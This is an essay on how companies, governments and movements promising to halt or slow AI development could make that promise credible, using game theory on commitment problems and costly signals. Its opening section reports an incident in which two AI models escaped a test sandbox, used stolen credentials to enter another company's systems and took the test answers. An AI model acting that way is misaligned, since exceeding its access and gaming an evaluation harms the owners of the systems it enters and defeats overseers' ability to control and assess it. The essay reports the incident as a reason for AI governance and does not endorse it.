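# How a Coalition That Promises to Halt AI Can Make the Promise Credible

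## Who is promising to halt AI, and to whom

Political movements, governments and AI companies have begun to promise to halt or slow the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Campaigners had been asking for a pause since at least 2023. In 2026 the idea reached people with some power to act on it: senior staff and chief executives at the leading AI companies, the British prime minister, and candidates who won in the American elections that November.

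These people want to restrain the building of AI models, the programs behind chatbots and behind AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own. Developers build a model by training it, using computers to adjust billions of numbers inside the program until it does well on enormous quantities of examples. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are named most often.

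Advocates of restraint fear that people will use strong models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that models will pursue aims their makers never gave them. An incident in July 2026 made the second fear concrete. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and get the answers to the test they were taking.

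### Halt, pause and pacing

Halting AI means indefinitely stopping the development of more capable AI. Pausing means stopping it for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing means continuing it more slowly.

People often treat slowing AI development and pausing it as the same thing, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the best-known advocates of slowing down, opposes a pause. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

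Proposals to halt AI permanently are rarer than headlines suggest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, sets out one of the most restrictive treaties on offer. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability.) The treaty would stop work on dangerous capabilities while letting people keep the safe AI applications they already have. Although the researchers use the word "halts", the stop would last only until development could continue without catastrophic risk, so it is a pause with a very demanding condition.

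Most plans for enforcing a halt rely on controlling compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, described the industry's discovery as "a way to turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence", in a comment published with the employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Compute is physical, and few companies own much of it. Kendall said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech for the British government, that five companies control 70 per cent of global AI compute, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier. A government that wanted to restrain AI could therefore focus on a small number of companies.

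### Training, self-improvement and release

Even a firm promise to stop does not by itself specify which activities will stop. A developer can refrain from training larger models, using AI to improve AI, or releasing a finished model to the public, and it can do any one of these without the others.

A promise to halt releases is the easiest to make and covers the least. According to an OpenAI disclosure that Nolan quotes, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an "internal-only research prototype" that the company never meant to release. It did its damage without any customer using it, so a promise about releases would not have covered it.

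A limit on the size of training runs goes further, but developers can also get more out of the same compute by finding better methods, and AI now does a growing part of that work. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over the design and training of their successors, and each generation may build the next one faster than people could. Nolan cites research Anthropic published in June, which reported that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code going into the company's codebase. A cap on training runs would only partly slow this process, while a ban on recursive self-improvement would still let human researchers train bigger models for as long as they could pay for them.

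Two people who both want to "stop AI" can be asking for different things. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has campaigned on AI risk for years, wants governments to halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", as its president put it in Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Amodei's November essay contains a milder proposal, speed limits to prevent only *full* recursive self-improvement.

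### Companies at the frontier

A coalition is any group that jointly promises restraint, whether its members are companies, states, parties or campaigners. Who needs to believe the promise depends on who makes it. A company's competitors are the hardest to convince, and they will not slow down if they suspect that the company won't.

In July 2026, before the companies themselves acted, people working at frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which eventually had 1,386 signatories. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development". They said competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone.

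That is a request, and nobody who signed it promised to slow anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to back it. Some went a little further in their personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that the companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only if countries acted together.

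The chief executives followed on 12 September, the day Amodei published his first essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer formerly called xAI, all endorsed its general direction within nine hours. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work, and Berkowitz noted that the four executives had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

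Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments, so they are proposals more than promises. Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because slowing further would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

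Politicians were listening as well as competitors. Members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which became the best-known hard-line alternative. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies already on top.

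Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected on different grounds. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Sacks's suspicion would vanish if the companies slowed down, but Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere.

### Governments in office

A government that promises to halt AI is speaking both to its own public, which wants to hear that somebody is in charge, and to rival states, which want to know whether they would lose by holding back. Rival states learn very little about that from a speech that comforts the public.

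The most developed offer from a government in late 2026 was Britain's. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

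- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that waiting for the G20 summit of November 2027 would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (Reuters, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

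Nothing on Burnham's list limits how large a model a developer may train, or how fast. Strict, time-consuming checks would slow development somewhat, but a developer with good paperwork and good monitoring could satisfy all four guardrails at full speed. The slogan "human control" does not limit development either. It describes a property that AI systems ought to have, and it becomes a promise of restraint only when a government adds that development must stop wherever developers cannot show that their systems have that property. Burnham has not said so.

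That may be why so many states can agree to it. In September, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway organized a joint declaration by 22 countries, including themselves, that humans must keep control of AI, as Aguirre recounts. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

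The United States and China matter most here, and they have promised each other the least. In September, around a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauds in his November essay. A hotline lets each side learn of the other's accidents sooner, but it does not oblige either to build less. At home, Trump's government chose the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

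### Movements and parties that want office

Movements have the least power of the three and make the boldest demands. They speak first to their own supporters, who supply signatures, money and votes, and through them to the lawmakers who want those votes.

Team Human launched in the autumn of 2026, led by online video creators who together claim more than 300 million subscribers. Its campaign page, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, reads "We demand one thing: slow down AI". The campaigners want governments to track AI chips as they track nuclear material, and the United States, China and other major nations to slow down together under a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Signatories in the United States give a postal code so that their signature can reach their representative, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, takes the signatures to Washington and Brussels.

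Team Human's headline demand is for a slowdown, but it also joins a call that nobody build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public agrees to go ahead. This second demand amounts to a long pause on one kind of AI. Someone who signed for the slowdown may not have noticed the pause, and a politician who later delivered only a modest slowdown could claim to have honoured the pledge.

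*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a Future of Life Institute project, is more specific. It rules out systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. In a poll published with it, 69 per cent of 1,004 likely American voters wanted superintelligence prohibited, at least for a time. The poll deserves some caution because campaigners published it to support their own cause.

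On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats from the Republicans, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Several winners had campaigned against the AI industry's data centres. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, highlights Gina Hinojosa, who unseated the governor of Texas after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and Sherrod Brown, who won an Ohio Senate seat from a man he called "the face of data centers".

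Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the result. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since a voter may care a lot about data centres and still vote for the party she would have chosen anyway. The local measures are less ambiguous, as 40 of 41 went against the industry by Gage's count.

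These winners promised to restrain the building of new compute, not to halt or pause AI development. Even so, Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of planned new data centre capacity in the United States. Developers would keep their existing data centres, though, and Newton objects that they can build new ones in other states or countries. A federal law could reach further, but the Democrats have only part of the power they need to pass one because, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Trump can veto any bill.

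When Hinojosa called for a moratorium she had no authority to order one, so all she risked was losing the votes of people who disliked the idea. As governor she will have to decide whether to act on her promise while developers, landowners and neighbouring states press her to do something else. The campaigns and companies that promise to halt or slow AI are in the same position, or hope to be. A campaign promises restraint before it has anything to restrain. A company promises to slow down at a level of capability it has not yet reached, and by the time it gets there the model will be worth far more to it. People have to decide whether to trust the promise before the promiser has power, and they find out whether they were right afterwards, when it is much harder to do anything about it.

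## Why the incentive to keep the promise weakens after power is won

A coalition can sincerely promise to halt AI and later break that promise. Economists and political scientists explained how this happens in work on floods, inflation and war, long before AI became a political issue.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A plan is time inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but will no longer be the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses there and announces that it will not pay for dams or levees. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But they can see that once the houses are built, the government will prefer to protect them. So they build there, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

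At every point, the government in this story does what is best given how things stand, which is what Kydland and Prescott mean by a "consistent" policy. But by the time it decides about the levees, the householders have already made their choice, and nothing it does now can change what they expected then. Carrying out the warning would only flood their homes. This problem arises even when everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its policies will do, so wiser leaders would not solve it. A law against building on the plain would solve it by ensuring that there are no houses to protect.

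Investment made before a halt to AI can weaken a government's incentive to carry it out. Suppose a party promises to stop AI development if it wins the next election. Investors who doubt the promise keep building data centres, and each one they finish makes the halt more expensive. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depended on the AI boom in July 2026, and a record third of American wealth depended on the same shares. A government that halted AI would be cutting the value of its own voters' savings, so investors who doubted the promise would have made it harder to keep.

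Alesina (1988), in *Macroeconomics and Politics*, describes a worse version of the problem, involving inflation. Workers and employers fix wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If they believe a government's promise of low inflation, they settle for small pay rises, and the government can then raise output by letting prices rise faster than wages. It gains from breaking the promise only because people believed it. Wage setters expect this and demand bigger rises, so the country ends up with high inflation and no extra output.

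The same thing could happen with AI. A coalition gains more by breaking its promise to halt if its rivals believe the promise and stop too, because it then takes the lead. If they doubt the promise, they keep going, and cheating only keeps the coalition level with them.

### When the promiser is getting stronger

Householders and wage setters can only adjust to what a government does, but a rival state can also attack, or race ahead, before the promiser becomes too strong to resist. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when some deal would leave both better off than war. One of his answers is that there is no authority above states to enforce the deal.

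He compares them to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. The usual remedy for broken promises, refusing to cooperate next time, does not help, because the one who trusted wrongly may be dead.

Fearon then considers a state whose military power is about to grow. Its rival could attack now, while it still has good odds, and the rising state would like to prevent this by promising not to exploit its future strength. But both states know that once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as its rival would accept rather than fight. If the expected shift in power is large compared with the cost of war, the declining state does better to attack at once than to wait and accept a worse peace later.

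Fearon assumes that the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. The rising state's promise fails because that state will be stronger by the time it has to keep the promise.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, coups and civil wars. To keep the peace, the side that is weak now has to promise its rival at least as much as the rival could seize by fighting today. But it can't credibly promise to give up what its future strength will let it take. When the shift in power is too large and too fast, the most it can credibly offer is less than the rival could get by force.

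Under Powell's condition, bargaining between two patient states over territory breaks down when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where *d* is the share of the territory's value that war would destroy and Δ is the coming rise in one side's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, bargaining breaks down when that side's chance of winning is due to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

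The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell describes another result of Fearon's, in which two states bargain over land that is a source of military strength. If each concession shifts the balance only slightly, the states never fight, and one gradually gives up land to the other. War occurs only when a single concession would shift the balance sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass would.

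AI could cause such a jump in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops it. A coalition that asks rivals to slow down now, in return for its own restraint once it controls the leading developers, faces the same problem in a less violent form. The rivals will want to know how far ahead of them it could get, and how quickly, if it changed its mind. If it could pull decisively ahead within months, they have good reason to keep building, even if its leaders are honest.

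### What voters can believe

Domestic politics has commitment problems too, since, as Powell notes, one Congress cannot bind another. *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition* (Alesina and Spear, 1987) summarizes what happens when politicians want both to hold office and to carry out policies that they or their supporters favour, but cannot bind themselves. Each party could win more votes by announcing a platform closer to the middle, but once elected it would have every reason to follow its own preferences. Voters who understand this ignore any platform that departs from those preferences. This holds even for candidates who care a great deal about winning and only slightly about policy, provided they have no later election to worry about.

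Voters who want AI halted can therefore learn more from a party's record before the halt became popular than from its manifesto. A party founded to stop AI is promising to do what it wants to do anyway. A party that mainly wants economic growth, and adopted the halt when polls began to favor it, will probably go back to pursuing growth.

Alesina and Spear's theory allows for some exceptions. Parties that expect to face each other over many elections can keep to more moderate policies to protect their reputations. Leaders in their last term are harder to hold to the programme, but Alesina and Spear suggest that the party's next candidates, who still need the voters' trust, compensate them for following it. A party in its first government after a single-issue campaign may have neither a reputation to protect nor an obvious successor to its leader.

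### When keeping the promise pays

The arguments so far fit into one condition. A promiser that weighs its interests coldly will keep its word if

*q* × *P* + *R* ≥ *G*

where *q* is the chance that others catch it breaking the promise, *P* is the penalty if they do, *R* is the value it places on restraint for its own sake, and *G* is what it would gain by going on.

For AI, *G* includes economic growth and military advantages such as better cyberattacks and weapons. It also includes not falling behind if rivals are secretly continuing to develop AI. The fear of falling behind can move people who want nothing else from AI. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

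*R* is mostly the catastrophe the promiser expects to avoid by stopping. It depends on how likely the promiser thinks the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much of the risk would remain if others carried on. A leader who becomes confident that her own side would build AI safely has a smaller *R*, even if she still thinks AI in general is dangerous.

The penalty for breaking the promise includes lost votes, sanctions and rivals' decision to resume development. It deters only in proportion to *q*, the chance that a breach is detected, and a government can lower *q* in ways a campaign can't, by classifying projects and appointing inspectors. Others also have to catch the breach in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock (2026)*, a model of a pause between two leading AI powers, finds that the less time there is to respond, the better monitoring must be to deter a secret advance.

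Invented numbers make the effect of taking office easier to see.

| | As the coalition judges it before winning power | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from going on (*G*) | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of being caught (*q*) | 50% | 30% |
| Penalty if caught (*P*) | 16 | 10 |
| Value placed on restraint (*R*) | 4 | 4 |
| *q* × *P* + *R* | 12 | 7 |

Before the election the coalition expects to keep its promise, because 12 is more than 10. In office it would break the promise, although it values restraint as much as before. For a larger penalty alone to make it keep the promise, other people would have to threaten it with a loss of about 87, more than eight times the one it faces. Alternatively, the value it places on restraint would have to rise from 4 to 27.

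### Power shift and type shift

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes one reason a promise about AI weakens, which it calls the power shift problem. A promiser that gains enough power may no longer mind penalties that would once have stopped it from breaking its promise. If AI makes a country vastly richer, for instance, losing a sum of money that would ruin it today becomes trivial. Other states normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with an overwhelming advantage may not need those dealings. Its own voters may not punish it either, particularly if it broke a promise to a foreign adversary and they were better off as a result.

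Promisers often try to tie their hands by arranging a penalty that they will suffer only if they break their word. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as everything the state could gain from its advantage. This is the condition above when detection is certain and the state places no value on restraint. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a state's reputation would be enough on its own.

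The type shift problem is that the promiser's aims may change. Standard signalling models assume that each state has a fixed "type", a set of hidden characteristics such as how aggressive it is. But governments replace their officials, and officials change their minds, perhaps especially when great power is within reach. A company's aims can change too. If Anthropic goes public, as it is preparing to, it will answer to shareholders who did not make its promises.

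Patell and Guest add type shift, the possibility that the promiser later turns aggressive, to their model. Suppose a rival can fight now and suffer a loss *c*, or trust the promise and suffer a loss *V* if the promiser turns aggressive. The rival holds off only if the chance of that happening is no greater than *c*/*V*. If being dominated would be ten times as bad as fighting now, the rival will fight when the chance is above 10 per cent, even if it is sure that today's leaders mean well.

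Their paper is about how the United States could reassure other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and it explicitly leaves aside the option of not building such AI. Applying their argument to a halt is therefore an inference. In their hardest case, the United States is certain to gain an overwhelming advantage and could then use it at once. A coalition that has really halted must first restart training, which takes time and gives others a chance to notice, so the power shift may be less abrupt. But a halt also requires giving up more. The United States could keep a promise not to threaten anyone and still use AI to grow rich, whereas a halting coalition gives up at least the growth that more capable models would have brought each year.

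Patell and Guest are also less pessimistic about ordinary conditions than about their hardest case. Rivals may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, or that the promiser would want to abuse it. A modest increase in confidence may then be enough to keep them from drastic action, and it only needs to last until the strategic situation changes.

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a coalition is sincere today, and a 15 per cent chance each year that a sincere coalition's aims drift and it stops being sincere. The chance that it is still sincere after five years is 0.70 × 0.85⁵, or about 31 per cent.

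These figures are made up, but they illustrate how the two factors compare. Being certain that the coalition is sincere today would raise the result only to 44 per cent. Keeping the initial 70 per cent but cutting the yearly drift from 15 to 5 per cent would raise it to 54 per cent. Over several years, then, learning how a coalition replaces its leaders and admits new members can be more useful than further scrutiny of the people who now run it.

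The calculation also assumes that a coalition never regains its sincerity. If an insincere coalition had a 10 per cent chance each year of becoming sincere again, perhaps after a frightening accident, the five-year figure would be 47 per cent. A constant yearly risk is also unrealistic, since aims are more likely to change at an election or a change of chief executive, or when a rival announces a breakthrough. Finally, 31 per cent is the chance that the coalition still wants to halt AI. The chance that the halt survives may be different, because a coalition that no longer wants the halt might keep it to avoid high penalties, and a sincere one might lose office.

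### A promiser that expects to die too

Some advocates of a halt would object that a coalition has nothing to gain by cheating if it believes superintelligent AI would kill everyone, its own members included. Such a coalition would need no penalty to deter it from breaking its promise.

This amounts to claiming that *R* in the condition is enormous, and the argument is good where the belief is sincere. It doesn't require certainty. Suppose that everyone else has stopped, and that a leader values winning the race at a tenth of what she would lose if AI killed everyone. She should refuse to go on if she puts the risk above about 9 per cent. If she values winning as highly as survival, the threshold is 50 per cent. Gaining power changes this little, because the catastrophe would kill her whether or not she held office.

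Her reasoning changes when the others have not stopped. If she puts the risk at 50 per cent if she goes on, and at 40 per cent if she stops and her rivals carry on, stopping removes only ten percentage points of risk and loses her the race. She may still think that worth doing, but the argument that racing is suicidal no longer settles the matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race (2026)*, which models a frontrunner and a laggard deciding whether to race or pause, finds that a mutual pause can hold if both sufficiently fear losing control of AI, and that less fear is needed when the winner's advantage is smaller.

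In the same model, confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate doubt makes a pause easier to sustain because neither side is sure that racing would succeed. An advocate who persuades a government that superintelligence is both deadly and close therefore gives it reasons both to stop and to race. Which prevails depends on how seriously the government takes the danger.

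Both sides also have to hold the belief. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, acknowledge that the United States and China may not be worried enough to agree to one. Many of a coalition's own members may have joined for other reasons. Several American candidates who won in November 2026 had campaigned against data centres, and their voters can oppose a nearby data centre without expecting AI to kill people. Once in office, members who hold the belief have to share decisions with ministers and generals who may never have held it.

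The belief also has to be about everyone's AI. A leader who thinks a rival's superintelligence would be lethal but her own would be safe has a strong reason to build it first. This makes Amodei's condition for stopping demanding. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that *nobody* could build AI safely, so it could continue while it trusted its own methods more than its competitors'.

A leader can also be certain that superintelligence would be fatal and still think that the next model will not be. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and they conclude that governments should stop well short of the danger. A leader under pressure can use the same uncertainty to justify building one more model, and then another, without ever deciding to build superintelligence.

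Finally, the coalition has to keep believing that a halt is needed. Axios reports that Altman told an interviewer the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. That kind of fear depends on recent incidents, and a successful halt would make them rarer. Some leaders may also sincerely come to believe that researchers have solved the safety problem, and would not see resuming as a betrayal. Scher and colleagues argue that a five-year pause might not be long enough to make AI safe. But a longer halt gives the coalition more time to change its mind. At the 15 per cent yearly drift used above, the chance that it is still sincere after ten years is about 14 per cent.

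## How costly signals can show sincerity before power is won

Voters and rivals can't see whether a coalition's leaders mean to halt AI, but they can judge sincerity by what the leaders will give up to be believed. Economists and political scientists call such a sacrifice a costly signal. It works when a sincere leader would accept the sacrifice but an impostor would not.

### Why the cost has to differ

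The idea began with *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), which describes an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones. A good worker is worth 2 to the employer and a poor one is worth 1. Education teaches nothing useful in this example, but a unit of it takes ½ a unit of effort for a good worker and 1 for a poor one.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Poor workers won't study if 2 − *y* is less than 1, so *y* must be above 1. Good workers will study if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1, so *y* must be below 2. With any requirement between 1 and 2 units, only the good workers study.

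Education sorts workers because it costs some of them more than others. If it cost everyone the same, Spence points out, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. He also describes a case where every worker gets the same education because employers would assume that anyone without it was less productive. The requirement persists although it conveys no information. Likewise, if every party had to promise an AI pause to be taken seriously, the promise would not show which parties were sincere.

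Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a coalition, in votes, allies and donations, and that some signal costs a sincere coalition 4 and an impostor 12. The sincere coalition gains 6 by sending it. The impostor would lose 2, so it has no reason to send the signal, and anyone who sees the signal can trust the sender.

But an impostor may want more than votes and donations. Suppose it expects to gain 100 from controlling AI once it is in office. It will still send the signal at a cost of 12, since it comes out 88 ahead. Sincere coalitions send the signal too, so nobody can tell the two apart. The coming shift in power therefore undermines the coalition's signals before the election as well as its promise in office.

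A more costly signal might help. If it were nine times as costly, it would cost the impostor 108, more than even a prize of 100, and the sincere coalition 36. A coalition that expects a halt to prevent a catastrophe might think that well worth it, but a small movement may not have the resources.

Timing matters too, because the impostor collects its 100 only if it wins. With a 10 per cent chance of winning, the prize is worth 10 to it and the signal costs 12, so it doesn't send the signal. With an even chance, the prize is worth 50, so it does. Sacrifices that campaigners made when a halt looked hopeless are therefore better evidence of sincerity than the same sacrifices made when victory was near. They are also impossible to fake afterwards. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose to send, from indices, which they can't change, and he notes that a person's past record becomes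 an index. But the record is evidence only of what the coalition used to want, so it is little help against a later change of aims.

### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty for breaking their word, or they can sink costs by paying for something now, whatever they do later. In the paper's models, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands makes war more likely.

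In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that these signals differ in two respects at once: when the promiser incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the promiser does next. Combining the two gives four kinds of cost. The examples below apply them to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the promiser pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | A party returns a large donation from an AI company |
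| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A leader publicly stakes her career on a halt |
| Installment | Later | No | A developer pays every year to host outside inspectors |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A developer deposits money that it gets back if it stops training |

Most real acts combine several of these. Mobilizing an army costs money, but it improves the odds of winning, which makes fighting more attractive later. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modeled both effects together and found that leaders can then bluff, contrary to Fearon's result. A coalition's gestures should be checked for similar benefits. Returning a donation loses money but wins publicity, which an impostor might value more than the donation.

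CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*. The brief aimed to help governments and companies avoid misreading one another, not to make a halt believable. Its examples of tied hands included votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. For sunk costs it suggested licensing requirements and heavy spending on test facilities. For installment costs it suggested tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centres, and for reducible costs, investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

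Few of these signals would expose an insincere coalition, because a government that plans to race ahead also wants good test facilities, and companies bear much of the cost of a licensing rule. CSET warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials who lack the technical context may misread a signal.

In one of CSET's cases, Anthropic held back its Claude model until another company released a similar one. CSET classed this as an installment cost. Amodei later said that the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Because the delay involved a real sacrifice, it is evidence of what Anthropic wanted at the time, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company would do as the frontrunner, with more to gain from continuing.

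### When the prize is control of AI

Patell and Guest worked out what each kind of cost can achieve when the promiser is certain to become overwhelmingly powerful. In their model, a state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The state sends a signal that costs *m*. The rival then either attacks, which costs each side *c*, or waits. If the rival waits, the state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive state gains *V* by using it, and a restrained one gains nothing.

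Suppose war costs 20 and the advantage is worth 100 to an aggressive state. If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained state will accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid war. An aggressive state will accept up to 120, since it avoids the war and also gains the 100. An aggressive state would therefore send any signal that a restrained state would, so the signal can't show which kind of state sent it. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the state owes them whether or not it abuses its power.

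Tied hands and reducible costs do better, though neither normally shows who is sincere. Both types are willing to tie their hands because they lose nothing by promising, and once the penalty matches the prize of 100, both keep the promise, so the rival doesn't need to know which type it faces. A deposit works the same way once it reaches 100, except that the state also loses the deposit if its rival attacks anyway.

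Tying hands does reveal the aggressive state in one case, when that state dreads leaving its advantage unused so much that it would rather fight immediately than accept the penalty. With the numbers above, this requires a penalty of at least 120 and a dread of at least 20. The nearest equivalent in domestic politics is a party so eager to build AI that it refuses to sign a binding pledge and campaigns openly against the halt.

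The result for sunk costs depends on Patell and Guest's assumption, which Spence did not make, that a signal costs a sincere coalition and an impostor the same amount. That is true of burning money or running an expensive advertising campaign. An act could still separate the two if it hurt an impostor far more than a sincere coalition. A coalition that wants to be believed should look for such acts, or for penalties so large that its sincerity no longer matters.

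### Taking a risk on a distrustful rival

Accepting a risk is another way to signal. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that two states that distrust each other can use costly signals to reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied this finding to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts at reassurance at the end of the Cold War.

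Suppose a government stops AI development first, hoping its rival will follow. If the rival carries on, the government loses 5. A sincere government gains 10 if both stop, so it should stop first whenever it thinks the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of following. A government that cares little about a joint halt gains only 2 from it, so it should stop first only if it thinks the chance is above 71 per cent. If both think the chance is about a half, only the sincere one will stop first.

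This does not hold for a government that means to cheat. If the rival's halt would let the cheating government secretly pull ahead and gain 100, it should stop first even when the chance that the rival responds is only 5 per cent. That makes it more willing to take the risk than the sincere government.

The solution is to ask for a smaller response. If a cheat could gain only 4 by exploiting the rival's concession, it would need a 56 per cent chance of a response to make signalling worthwhile, so it would not signal at even odds. Two states that distrust each other would do better to begin with limited steps, such as a short pause on one kind of training run, than with a single agreement on which everything depends.

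### Do people believe costly signals?

So far this has all been theory, and it assumes that people interpret signals sensibly. Quek tested this in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of the four kinds of cost, and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

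| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

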